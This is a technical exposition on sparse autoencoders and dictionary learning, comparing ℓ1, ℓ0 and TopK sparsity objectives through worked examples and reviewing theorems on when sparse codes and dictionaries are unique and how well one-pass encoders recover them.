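Multiplying a latent by c > 0 and dividing its atom by c leaves DZ unchanged. It also leaves the number of nonzero entries unchanged, so it does not affect the ℓ0 penalty or the limit k. But it multiplies the ℓ1 penalty on that latent by c. With c = 0.1, a latent at 3.0 drops to 0.3 and its penalty falls by 90%.

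Hoyer explains that if nothing fixes the scale, the optimizer can keep enlarging the atoms and shrinking the codes until the penalty is almost zero. λ then has no effect on the solution, and the problem reduces to factorization without sparsity. Hoyer prevents this by giving every atom length 1. Limiting the length to at most 1 also works, because lengthening a shorter atom always lowers the ℓ1 penalty.

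The alternative is to change the penalty. In April 2024, Conerly and colleagues let the atoms have any length and replaced the ℓ1 term with

α(z₁‖d₁‖ + … + z_m‖d_m‖).

Each term is a latent's activation times the length of its atom, which is the length of what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Dividing the atom by c and multiplying the activation by c leaves this product unchanged, which is why Rajamanoharan and colleagues call it the reparameterisation-invariant ℓ1 penalty. For example, an activation of 1.5 with an atom of length 2 has the same penalty as an activation of 3.0 with an atom of length 1.

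The two approaches target the same factorization. After training, Conerly and colleagues multiply each latent's encoder weights and bias by ‖d_i‖ and divide its atom by ‖d_i‖. This gives an autoencoder with unit atoms and the same reconstructions, whose ordinary ℓ1 penalty equals the weighted penalty before rescaling. Training can still differ because the optimizer takes different steps. Conerly and colleagues believed that the weighted penalty was their most important improvement over their earlier setup, but they had not tested every change separately.

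The JumpReLU threshold depends on scale, although the ℓ0 objective does not, so thresholds can be compared only between atoms of equal length.

Fixing the scale can also bring back shrinkage. The 2026 method with total budgets penalizes the squared norms of both factors, which keeps either factor from growing without limit but also pulls every active code entry toward zero. An ℓ0 constraint alone would not cause this shrinkage.

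### When TopK's ranking minimizes the error

TopK always finds the closest k-sparse code to the pre-activations u. Whether that code also gives the best reconstruction of x depends on the atoms. Suppose that the encoder is tied, the atoms have length 1, and S is the set of latents that TopK keeps, all with positive pre-activations. Expanding the square gives a reconstruction error of

‖x − b‖² − (sum of u_i² over i in S) + (sum of u_i u_j d_i·d_j over pairs i ≠ j in S).

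If the atoms are orthogonal, the last sum is zero. The error is then smallest when S contains the k largest pre-activations, which are the ones TopK keeps.

With atoms of unequal length, this can fail even without overlap. Let x − b = (2, 3), with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 4). The best values for the two latents are 2 and 0.75. With k = 1, ranking by value keeps the first latent and leaves a squared error of 9, whereas keeping the second would leave an error of 4.

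Multiplying each value by its atom's length gives scores of 2 and 3, which rank the latents correctly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses such scores and describes them as common practice. Each of its latents writes to several layers of a language model, so the paper joins a latent's atoms for all those layers into one long vector and uses that vector's length.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) trains a single code for two versions of a language model, with one atom per latent for each version. Its sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its two atoms' lengths. If the lengths are 3 and 4, the sum is 7, but the vector formed by joining the atoms end to end in one list of coordinates has length 5. Only the joined length measures the size of the combined output, so weighting activations by the sum can rank latents differently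 than weighting them by the joined length.

The correct score also depends on the encoder. Multiplying by the atom's length is right if the encoder outputs the best value for each latent. A tied encoder would instead output d_i·(x − b), which gives 2 and 12 in the example, and we have to divide these by the atoms' lengths to get the correct scores of 2 and 3. With unit atoms, all these scores agree.

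No rescaling removes the last sum in the error formula, so the ranking can still fail when atoms overlap.

### One input with two exact codes

A small fixed dictionary shows how the three objectives come apart. It has five unit atoms in three dimensions, and the bias is zero:

a₁ = (0.966, 0, 0.259) and a₂ = (−0.966, 0, 0.259)

b₁ = (0, 0.5, 0.866), b₂ = (0.433, −0.25, 0.866) and b₃ = (−0.433, −0.25, 0.866)

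The input is x = a₁ + a₂, or (0, 0, 0.518). The two a atoms are 150° apart and mostly cancel, so x is about half as long as either of them. The three b atoms are spaced evenly around x, each at 30° to it. Adding them with a weight of 0.199 each also gives exactly x.

| Code | Active latents | Sum of values | ½ × squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₂ | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| b₁, b₂ and b₃ | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
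| one b | 1 | 0.45 | 0.0335 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.1340 |

Nonnegativity alone does not determine which of the two exact codes to use. It also allows mixtures of them, such as half of each, which activates all five latents.

**The ℓ1 penalty** favours the three b atoms. With unit atoms, the sum of the values is the total length of the scaled atoms, which is at least the length of x when the code is exact. The b atoms all point roughly toward x, so their total of 0.60 is close to the minimum of 0.518. The a atoms need a total of 2.00 because each cancels most of what the other contributes.

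The weight λ changes the latents' values but not the choice of atoms. Setting the derivative to zero gives each b latent the value (0.448 − λ)/2.25, and neither a latent becomes active. At λ = 0.1, each b latent has a value of 0.155 and the reconstruction is 78% as long as x. All three b latents stay active until λ reaches 0.448, when they switch off together. According to Nadisic and colleagues, one drawback of ℓ1 penalties is that λ has no explicit relation to the number of nonzero entries, so users have to find a suitable value by trial and error.

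**The ℓ0 penalty** never favours the three b atoms, because the a atoms reconstruct x equally well with one fewer latent. The objective is 2λ for the a pair, λ + 0.0335 for one b atom and 0.1340 for the empty code. The pair is therefore best for λ below 0.0335, one b atom is best from there up to about 0.10, and the empty code is best above that. The cancellation between the a atoms doesn't affect the penalty, which counts nonzero latents regardless of their size.

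**The TopK constraint** leads to one b at k = 1 and to the pair at k = 2. At k = 3, both exact codes are allowed and have zero error, so the objective is the same for both. Some mixtures, such as a₁ with b₁ and b₃, are also exact.

In this example, the best codes at k = 1 and k = 2 are also each best under the ℓ0 penalty for some λ, but this is not always true. If we remove the b atoms, half the squared error is 0.134 for the empty code, 0.125 for a single a and 0 for the pair. With k = 1, the best TopK code is a single a. Under the ℓ0 penalty, a single a is not best for any λ, because the pair is best for λ below 0.067 and the empty code is best above it.

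The full dictionary also shows why ranking fails when atoms overlap. The inner product with x is 0.448 for each b and only 0.134 for each a, so a tied TopK encoder with k = 2 keeps two b latents and misses the exact pair. Because the two b atoms overlap, the reconstruction also overshoots x, and its squared error is 0.117, compared with 0.067 for one b.

Peharz and colleagues use a more careful method that picks one atom at a time, refits the values and compares the remaining atoms with what is left of x. It also picks two b atoms here, but refitting reduces the squared error to 0.021. Finding a₁ and a₂ requires considering them together.

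### What to do with a spare atom

When the dictionary is learned too, the penalty also affects which atoms are worth having. Suppose that A and B are orthogonal features of length 1 that sometimes occur together, and that the dictionary has an atom for each and room for one more. Should the extra atom represent the combination (A + B)/√2?

The input A + B activates two latents at 1 each if the dictionary has only A and B. With the combined atom, it activates one latent at √2. Both codes are exact, so only the penalties differ:

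- Under ℓ0, the cost of this input falls from 2 to 1, in units of λ.
- Under ℓ1, the sum of the values falls from 2 to 1.41.
- Under TopK with k = 2 or more, the combined atom gains nothing, because the error was already zero.
- Under TopK with k = 1, the squared error falls from 1 to 0, so the combined atom is needed for an exact reconstruction.

The ℓ1 and ℓ0 results differ more when the features have unequal strengths. The input 2A + B can be written as 1.41 times the combined atom plus A, which reduces the sum of the latent values from 3 to 2.41. But this code still has two active latents, so the ℓ0 penalty stays the same. Using only the combined atom removes one active latent but adds 0.25 to the reconstruction loss (half the squared error), so it lowers the ℓ0 objective only if λ is above 0.25. An ℓ0 penalty therefore favours combined atoms mainly for features that occur together in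 fairly constant proportions.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* illustrates the incentive with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six atoms, such as "blue" and "square", and use two for each coloured shape. A dictionary with nine atoms can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one per input. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information. In the paper's experiment, a second sparse autoencoder decomposed the atoms of a trained one and split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

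Hoyer had used the same incentive to argue for sparsity. He generated 3 by 3 pixel images from ten features: the six horizontal and vertical bars, and four double bars, each made of two neighbouring parallel bars. Parallel bars do not share pixels, so if A and B are neighbouring parallel bars with unit norm, their double bar with unit norm is (A + B)/√2. With ten atoms, his ℓ1 method recovered all ten features. Factorization without a sparsity penalty found the six single bars when given six atoms, but did not recover all six when given ten. Six atoms are enough for zero reconstruction error, so minimizing that error does not determine the other four.

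The combined atoms were correct for Hoyer's data because he had included the double bars as features of their own. In the example with colours and shapes, the combined atoms distract from the underlying features. The penalties cannot distinguish these cases because they depend only on the activation vectors, not on how the data was generated.

A combined atom also takes a place in the dictionary that could go to a feature not yet covered. Suppose the dictionary has atoms for A and B and room for one more, a third orthogonal feature C occurs by itself with strength 1, and λ = 0.1. Under ℓ0, an atom for C lowers the objective by 0.4 each time C occurs, while the combined atom lowers it by 0.1 each time A and B occur together. The combined atom is therefore the better choice only if A and B occur together more than four times as often as C occurs. Under ℓ1 the reductions are 0.405 and 0.054,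 so the threshold rises to about 7.6 times as often.

Both ratios fall as λ grows, but they are not directly comparable because λ means something different under each penalty. Under TopK with k = 2, the atom for C is better however rare C is. The features still missing from a large dictionary tend to be rare, which suggests that combined atoms should become more common under ℓ1 and ℓ0 as dictionaries grow.

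### With no atom to spare

Features can also mix when the dictionary has only two atoms. Suppose the inputs A, B and A + B are equally common. With k = 1, the correct atoms A and B reconstruct the single features exactly but leave a squared error of 1 on A + B.

Tilting the first atom toward B by an angle φ raises the error on A to sin²φ and lowers the error on A + B to 1 − sin 2φ. For small angles, the increase is about φ² and the decrease is about 2φ, so a small tilt reduces the total error. The best angle is about 32°, which reduces the total error from 1 to 0.38.

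*Sparse but Wrong* proves a general version of this result. If the autoencoder activates fewer latents than there are features in the input, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. In one experiment, inputs contained 11 of 50 orthogonal features on average, and the features were correlated. An autoencoder trained with only five active latents per input had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. When features tend to exclude each other, the atoms acquire negative components of one another instead.

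A k larger than necessary causes a different problem. With k = 2, the atoms A and B reconstruct all three inputs exactly, but so do atoms that lean away from each other. If the first atom tilts 20° away from B and the second 20° away from A, both single features become positive combinations of the two atoms. The error stays at zero, so the TopK objective doesn't push the atoms back to A and B. *Sparse but Wrong* also reports mixed features after training with 18 active latents instead of 11, although many latents were still correct.

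An ℓ0 penalty rules out atoms that lean apart, because each single feature would then need two latents. When λ is below about 0.19, it also keeps the atoms from leaning together, because A + B uses both latents and tilting an atom would only add error on the single features. Above 0.19, the loss is lower when A + B uses a single latent, even with the resulting error, and the first atom tilts as it does under TopK with k = 1.

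In this example, the ℓ1 penalty always tilts the atoms slightly toward each other. As they tilt, the sum of the values for A + B falls in proportion to the angle, while the objective for the single features rises only with the square of the angle. At λ = 0.1, the objective summed over the three inputs is lowest when each atom tilts by about 5°, which reduces it from 0.380 to 0.373. A weaker penalty gives a smaller tilt.

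The table shows what each objective favours when the codes are optimal. It does not show whether a single factorization achieves the minimum, which depends on the data as well as the penalty.

| Situation | ℓ1 penalty | ℓ0 penalty | At most k active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several exact codes | smallest sum of values, hence atoms that point toward the input | fewest active latents, even if their atoms nearly cancel | any exact code with k or fewer active latents |
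| A latent that barely reduces the error | reduced in value, or switched off | switched off if it saves less than λ | kept if there is room for it |
| A spare atom for features that occur together | favoured | favoured if their proportions are nearly constant | favoured only for inputs with more than k features |
| One atom each for two correlated features | atoms lean slightly toward each other | atoms stay correct if λ is small | atoms mix if k is too small and are undetermined if k is too large |

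## When the targeted factorization is unique

Two researchers could reach the same minimum value of one of these objectives with different atoms or codes. Even with a known dictionary, an input may have more than one best code. When only the activations are known, more than one dictionary may fit them equally well.

The dictionary is never completely unique, because its atoms can be reordered and a latent can be rescaled if its atom is rescaled inversely. Requiring unit-length atoms limits the scaling factor to 1 or −1. If codes can have either sign, each atom is therefore determined only up to sign. Nonnegative codes rule out the factor of −1, so only the order remains arbitrary.

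### Spark and the code for a known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary D is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same reconstruction. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If 2k is below the spark, any 2k atoms are linearly independent, so z = z′.

By the same argument, an exact code with fewer than spark/2 active latents is the unique sparsest one. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) states the theorem in this form. The result therefore applies to TopK's constraint and, for exact codes, to the ℓ0 penalty.

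The spark is at most d + 1, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary gives unique k-sparse codes if d is at least 2k. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that allows k up to 384. But trained dictionaries are not random, so they may be exceptions. If a dictionary contains an atom and its exact opposite, its spark is 2, and the theorem does not guarantee unique codes even for k = 1. Checking the condition for a given dictionary is NP-hard.

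The coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two unit-length atoms, gives a bound that is easy to compute. Any s atoms are linearly independent if μ(s − 1) < 1, so k-sparse codes are unique if μ(2k − 1) < 1. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the condition as μ(k − 1) < 1, which is too weak. Three atoms in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120° have μ = 0.5 and satisfy this weaker condition for k = 2, but the middle atom is the sum of the other two, so it has two codes that use at most two atoms. For 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, the correct condition can hold only up to k = 14, and Makhzani and Frey's guarantee has the same limit.

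*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* also cites a 2025 result that a TopK autoencoder with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error must have a dictionary with spark above 2k. This follows if the encoder recovers every k-sparse code, but zero error on the data is not enough. If a dead latent's atom duplicates another atom, the error stays at zero but the spark falls to 2.

### What nonnegative codes add

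If z and z′ are nonnegative, z − z′ can be positive only where z is positive and negative only where z′ is positive. All k-sparse nonnegative codes are therefore unique exactly when no nonzero w with Dw = 0 has at most k positive and at most k negative entries. A dependence among 2k atoms doesn't break uniqueness if its signs split unevenly. For example, an atom d and its opposite −d sum to zero with two positive weights, so they cause no ambiguity at k = 1. At k = 2, the input d can also be written as 2d + (−d), although the ℓ0 penalty is still lower for the single latent.

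The five-atom dictionary from the previous section has spark 4, so the spark bound guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. Yet the input a₁ + a₂ has no other exact code with two or fewer latents, so the pair is unique at k = 2. Other inputs are less fortunate:

a₁ + 2.23b₃ = a₂ + 2.23b₂

At certain strengths, even a combination of a₁ and a₂ can be written using a different pair, since 0.911a₁ + 1.089a₂ equals 0.199b₁ + 0.398b₃. Both sides of this equation are nonnegative codes with two active latents.

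Such coincidences are rare. Two different pairs of atoms span planes that here meet only in a line, so almost all combinations of strengths avoid the overlap. More generally, if any k + 1 atoms are linearly independent, different sets of k atoms span different subspaces, and almost every k-sparse code is unique. This requires the spark to exceed only k + 1, rather than 2k. The result assumes exact reconstruction. If some error is allowed, inputs near an overlap have two codes that are almost equally good.

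Sometimes nonnegativity determines the code without a sparsity penalty. Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008), in *On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations*, prove that if the row span of the matrix contains a vector with all entries positive, a sufficiently sparse nonnegative solution is the only nonnegative solution. The required sparsity depends on a measure of coherence. For a dictionary, the row-span condition means that some vector has a positive inner product with every atom, so all atoms lie on the same side of a plane through the origin.

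If no such h exists, some nonnegative, nonzero w satisfies Dw = 0, and adding any positive multiple of w to an exact code gives another exact code. A single pair of opposite atoms is enough to cause this. Zhu and colleagues found nearly opposite pairs in trained autoencoders, and 12,288 atoms in random directions in 768 dimensions would practically never all fall on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. So in a typical sparse autoencoder, the sparsity requirement has to select the code.

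The five atoms lie on one side, with h = (0, 0, 1). Seen along that direction, they form the corners of a pentagon in the order a₁, b₁, a₂, b₃, b₂. If a code uses only two neighbouring corners, its input has no other nonnegative code of any sparsity. The atoms a₁ and a₂ are not neighbours, which is why the three b atoms can replace them.

### When the ℓ1 solution is the sparsest one

Among exact nonnegative codes, finding the one with the smallest sum is a linear program. *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013) uses the duality theory of linear programs to study when its solution is unique. A code z is the unique solution exactly when its active atoms are linearly independent and some vector y satisfies

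y·d_i = 1 for every active latent, and y·d_i < 1 for every inactive one.

To prove one direction, let z′ be any exact nonnegative code. The sum of its entries is at least the sum of (y·d_i)z′_i, which equals y·x. Since y·x is also the sum of the entries of z, z′ cannot have a smaller sum than z. The two sums are equal only if z′ uses no atoms beyond those active in z, and in that case independence gives z′ = z.

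For the input a₁ + a₂, the vector y = (0, 0, 1.155) has inner product 1 with each b and 0.30 with each a, so the unique ℓ1 solution uses the three b atoms. The ℓ0 solution is also unique, but it uses a₁ and a₂. Uniqueness under one penalty therefore does not guarantee that the other penalty gives the same code.

Donoho and Tanner found a geometric condition, outward neighborliness, which *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) describes as necessary and sufficient for ℓ1 minimization to recover every k-sparse nonnegative code. It requires every group of k atoms to form a face of the smallest convex set containing the origin and all the atoms, and that face must not contain the origin. In the five-atom dictionary, seven of the ten pairs form such a face. The exceptions are a₁ with a₂, a₁ with b₃, and a₂ with b₂.

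### An unknown dictionary with k-sparse codes

When the dictionary is also unknown, the data must include enough different combinations of atoms. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider exact data from a dictionary of m atoms whose spark is above 2k. If the data include samples generated from k + 1 random codes for each set of k atoms, then with probability one every k-sparse factorization with m atoms matches the original up to the order and scale of the atoms. The alternative dictionary need not satisfy the spark condition. They draw the nonzero code values uniformly between 0 and 1, so their result applies directly to nonnegative codes.

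Their deterministic version uses more data. Its proof starts from the inputs that use one set of k atoms. Any k of these inputs span the same subspace as the atoms. A competing dictionary has finitely many supports, so with enough inputs, k of them must share a support in that dictionary. The atoms of that support then span the same subspace. Once every subspace has a match, a combinatorial lemma matches the individual atoms, which lie where the subspaces intersect.

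The number of samples grows with the number of possible supports. For 12,288 latents and k = 32, about 10⁹⁷ inputs are sufficient in the random version, though nobody has shown that so many are necessary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on only 8 × 10⁹ tokens.

Garfinkle and Hillar relax several of these requirements. Their data contain noise, and the error in the recovered atoms is at most a constant times the error in the reconstructions. The data need only some of the possible supports, provided that

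- every atom occurs in the same number r of them,
- the supports containing an atom have no other atom in common, and
- the atoms in the union of any two of these supports are linearly independent.

A set of m supports can be enough to guarantee uniqueness, but each support still needs a combinatorial number of inputs, so the total is far too large to be practical. In simulations of small problems, a small fraction of the inputs required by the guarantee was usually enough.

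The theorem also allows for spare latents, but each latent beyond the true number removes r − 1 atoms from the guarantee. If every atom occurs in r = 32 supports, each spare latent removes 31 atoms, so even a slight overestimate of the dictionary's size weakens the guarantee considerably.

A second theorem drops the limit k and covers factorizations that minimize the total number of nonzero entries, subject to an error limit for each input. This is close to the ℓ0 objective for JumpReLU. The difference is that the JumpReLU objective, with a fixed λ, can allow a larger error on one input in order to use one fewer latent there.

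*Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses the spark condition, sparsity and enough dimensions in the network's representation to explain why sparse autoencoders work. In that paper, the spark condition applies to the true map from features to activations, which researchers cannot observe in a language model.

### A local condition for the ℓ1 penalty

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that must hold at every local minimum of the nonnegative ℓ1 factorization with unit-length atoms and a learned bias. The derivation doesn't assume that any true features generated the data.

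For example, suppose there are two latents, each off for some inputs, and let z̄₂ be the mean of z₂. The condition is then that −d₁·d₂ must lie between the smallest and largest values of (z₂ − z̄₂)/z̄₂ over the inputs where the first latent is off. The same must hold with the latents exchanged.

Suppose again that the inputs A, B and A + B are equally common, with A and B orthogonal, and that the codes are exact. The mean of z₂ is 2/3, and the first latent is off only for B, where z₂ = 1. The only value is then 0.5, but orthogonal atoms require 0, so A and B are not a local minimum. If a fourth equally common input contains neither feature, the mean falls to 1/2 and the values range from −1 to 1, so atoms at any angle satisfy the condition. Inputs with both latents off matter because, without them, a change in the bias can replace part of the latents' contribution.

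A dictionary that passes this test isn't necessarily unique, or even a local minimum. Trained autoencoders passed Dorrell's tests on their own training data but did increasingly worse on more distant datasets. Whether a feature satisfies the conditions may therefore depend partly on the choice of training data.

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, prove a necessary and sufficient condition for a related nonnegative factorization to be unique. But they penalize squared weights and activities instead of the ℓ1 norm, and they assume fewer features than dimensions, whereas sparse autoencoders usually have more.

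| Penalty | Unique code for a known dictionary | Unique dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative ℓ1 | active atoms independent, and a suitable y exists | local necessary conditions (Dorrell) |
| Nonnegative ℓ0 | exact code with fewer than spark/2 active latents | smallest total count with limited error per input (Garfinkle and Hillar) |
| At most k active | 2k below the spark | exact data (Hillar and Sommer) or noisy data (Garfinkle and Hillar) |

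### Two autoencoders trained on the same data

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* studies whether two separately trained autoencoders must agree, which researchers can test without knowing any true features. It first proves that two autoencoders can share a dictionary and still encode the same input differently. For example, with k = 2, a dictionary might contain the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The input (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. One encoder can use the first pair and another the second, so both reconstruct the input perfectly with no active latent in common.

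The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionaries and the codes nearly agree. Let ε be the largest reconstruction error of either autoencoder on any input. The assumptions are:

- Every support that occurs contains exactly k latents, and every atom is the only one shared by some two of these supports.
- For any two supports that occur, every code z on their union satisfies (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖², with the same δ < 1. This is a restricted isometry property that applies only to combinations found in the data.
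- The codes on each support vary in all k directions. A constant ζ > 0 measures how much.
- Inputs have length at most B, and ρ ≤ √(1 − δ)/4, where

ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

After reordering and possible sign changes, matching atoms then differ by at most 2ρ, and the two codes for any input differ by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ).

Both bounds go to zero with ε. The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's, because it matches the subspaces of the supports before the atoms.

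The proof checker Lean has verified these bounds. Formalizing the proof showed that the original assumption about variation in the codes was too weak, so the paper now uses a stronger one. Lean has not checked the step from that assumption to the constant ζ, which has a conventional proof.

The theorem allows codes of either sign, so it covers both TopK and AbsTopK. It generally does not cover ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders because their number of active latents varies.

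Real autoencoders are far from meeting the error condition. The paper's experiments use k = 40 and inputs of length 1. For such inputs, ζ cannot exceed (1 + ε)/√(1 − δ), so the largest error the theorem permits is about 0.007, even with δ = 0. On activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, the lowest mean squared error was 0.148, or a typical error of 0.38, which is more than 50 times that limit.

The experiments also leave δ uncertain. For each input, the paper takes the 80 latents with the largest pre-activations and measures how far the eigenvalues of their atoms' inner-product matrix are from 1. It reports the average squared deviation (0.183 for TopK), but δ depends on the largest deviation over all pairs of supports.

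The table compares pairs of autoencoders with 4,096 latents that differ only in their random seeds. Atom similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms. Support overlap is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. The synthetic data come from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions.

| Autoencoder | Synthetic: atom similarity | Synthetic: support overlap | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: atom similarity | Pythia: support overlap |
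|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| AbsTopK with isometry term | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The synthetic comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage. The true codes have both signs, so a nonnegative autoencoder needs two latents per feature but has only one.

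The results on Pythia do not follow the theorem's pattern. The five-step encoder had the lowest error but also the least consistent atoms and codes, which the paper attributes to optimization. The isometry term, which penalizes eigenvalues far from 1, lowered the overlap between the encoders' codes. But when a greedy sparse-coding algorithm computed the codes from the same dictionaries, the term raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, which suggests that the term made the sparse-coding problem itself less ambiguous.

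### Recovering true features by training

The theorems so far concern factorizations already found. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) also proves that a training algorithm can find the right one. The proof assumes that n true features generate the activations with nonnegative codes of length 1. It also assumes that the number of active features per input stays bounded as n grows, that active features are strong enough on average, and that the cosine between any two features tends to zero. Among the inputs that contain a given feature, the share that also contains any other given feature must be far below 1/√n.

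Any other factorization that meets these conditions has nearly the same feature directions, except that it may split a feature into several pieces. A nonnegative combination of the pieces then points in almost the original direction. This result doesn't depend on a particular penalty or require knowing the number of features.

Language features probably violate the limit on co-occurrence, which is 1/√n for n features, or 0.9% for 12,288. For example, a general feature for code would occur every time a feature for Python code did. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with 256 features, where the limit was 6.25%, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit.

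The recovery theorem also assumes that the features are random Gaussian vectors that occur about equally often, that all latents have the same fixed negative bias, and that the output scale is so small that each latent learns independently of the others. If there are enough latents and the bias is in the right range, each feature has a latent that aligns almost perfectly with it after a bounded number of training steps.

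With a ReLU, the fixed negative bias would imply a nonnegative ℓ1 penalty. But the theorem requires a smooth activation such as softplus, so it covers none of the three penalties. Chen and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would extend it to ReLU.

The required width is also unrealistic. If each latent is active on a fraction p of inputs and each input contains s equally strong features, the theorem needs roughly n(1/p)^s latents. For p = 0.01 and s = 3, that is a million latents per feature. The simulations needed at most three per feature because their latents interacted. Once one latent learns a feature, the reconstruction removes it from the remaining error, so other latents would reduce the error less by learning it too.

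*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves recovery in a more extreme case, where almost every input contains a single feature and no two features have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy the second requirement, so the theorem cannot apply when there are sixteen features per dimension.

Chen and colleagues also compared three training runs per method on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, looking only at the latents with the strongest or most selective activations. Autoencoders with an ℓ1 penalty learned more consistent features than TopK autoencoders in every comparison. This is some evidence that ℓ1 training is more reproducible, but it does not show that the ℓ1 factorization is unique. Runs can agree because they share the same data and a similar encoder, and even if the global minimum is unique, training can stop at different local minima.

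## Checking whether a trained encoder solves the implied problem

The activation function exactly solves the small problem centred on the pre-activation u, but the full sparse-coding problem has the reconstruction error in place of ½‖z − u‖². For a tied encoder with u = Dᵀ(x − b) and atoms of length 1, expanding both squares gives

½‖x − b − Dz‖² = ½‖z − u‖² + (sum of z_i z_j d_i·d_j over pairs i < j) + a constant.

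The encoder leaves out the sum over pairs. That sum is positive when two active atoms point in similar directions, because both latents then account for the same part of the input.

### When one step is enough

If the atoms are orthonormal (length 1 and mutually orthogonal), the sum is zero for every code, and one step solves the full problem under any of the three penalties. But a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can't be orthonormal. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference. For an input x = Dz, the inner product of x with d_i is z_i plus the sum of z_j d_i·d_j over the other active latents, so a latent can have a large pre-activation even though its feature is absent.

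One step can still be exact for particular inputs. Under the ℓ1 penalty with weight λ, the encoder's code is optimal if the interference is zero at every active latent and the pre-activation minus the interference is at most λ at every inactive latent.

### Two overlapping atoms

Take two atoms of length 1 with inner product 0.6, no bias, and the input x = d₁. The pre-activations of a tied encoder are (1, 0.6). With λ = 0.1, the three encoders give:

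| Activation | Encoder's code | Best code | Objective, encoder | Objective, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with shift 0.1 | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.9, 0) | 0.240 | 0.095 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.447 | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 0.380 | 0.100 |
| TopK with k = 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU encoder gets the first latent right but also activates a second one, whose feature is absent. In the best ℓ1 code, the second latent stays off because the residual, 0.1d₁, has an inner product of 0.06 with d₂, which is less than the penalty of 0.1 per unit of activation.

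TopK is right because its ranking is correct and k matches the number of features. With k = 2, it would output (1, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.36, although an exact code exists.

Raising the JumpReLU threshold to 0.7 removes the false activation of 0.6, but also removes true activations below 0.7. The input 0.65d₂ now gets an empty code, although keeping the latent would reduce half the squared error by 0.21 and add a penalty of only 0.1. The new threshold also fails for stronger inputs, since 1.2d₁ gives the second latent a pre-activation of 0.72, which is above the threshold.

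A threshold of 0.7 implies a penalty of 0.245 per active latent, but the penalty in the objective is 0.1. So a learned threshold may reflect the overlap between atoms rather than the penalty per latent. The earlier calculation of where trained thresholds stop also suggests this.

An untied encoder can fix this example. If w₁ = (d₁ − 0.6d₂)/0.64, its inner product is 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂. Defining w₂ the same way, with d₁ and d₂ swapped, makes the pre-activations equal the true strengths for every combination of the two features. This encoder is more sensitive to noise than a tied one, because w₁ has length 1.25 instead of 1.

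### Why untying the encoder is not enough

This solution requires each encoder column to be orthogonal to every atom except its own, that is, WᵀD = I. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-pass encoder cannot recover all sparse codes when there are more latents than dimensions.

The proof assumes that any code with up to K active latents can occur, for some K of at least 2. Suppose a ReLU encoder recovers every such code. When only latent i is active, its pre-activation must equal its strength, and the others must be zero or negative. When i and j are both active, each pre-activation is the sum of its values when i and j are active alone. Latent i then has the right value only if latent j contributes zero to it. Applying this to every pair gives WᵀD = I, a matrix of rank m. But W and D have only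 d rows, so the product has rank at most d, which is less than m, a contradiction.

The argument extends to JumpReLU and to TopK with k ≥ 2, because both pass the pre-activations of active latents through unchanged. However, it is a worst-case result that requires every pair of latents to occur together, and it does not give the size of the error. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is consistent with earlier theorems showing that one-pass encoders recover most randomly drawn codes.

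Vafaii and colleagues prove a probabilistic counterpart for a model in which features are independently on or off and the noise is Gaussian. If an atom is neither orthogonal nor parallel to some other atom, no function of a single fixed projection of x gives the exact probability that its feature is on. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders therefore can't compute this probability exactly, even when there are no more atoms than dimensions. The theorem doesn't cover TopK, because each TopK latent's output depends on the other latents.

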